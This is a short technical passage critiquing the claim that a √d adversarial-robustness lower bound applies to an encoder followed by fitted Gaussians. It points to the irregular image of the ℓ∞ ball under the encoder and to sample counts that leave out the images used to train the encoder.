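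Setting d to 128 is not enough to make the √d formula apply here. The encoder maps the ℓ∞ ball around an image to an irregular region whose shape varies from image to image. The lower bound requires an adversary that can shift a whole class by the same vector, and changing each pixel by at most ε may not produce such a shift in the encoder's output. Fitting the Gaussians also accounts for only part of the total number of examples, because training the encoder and the added layers required images too.
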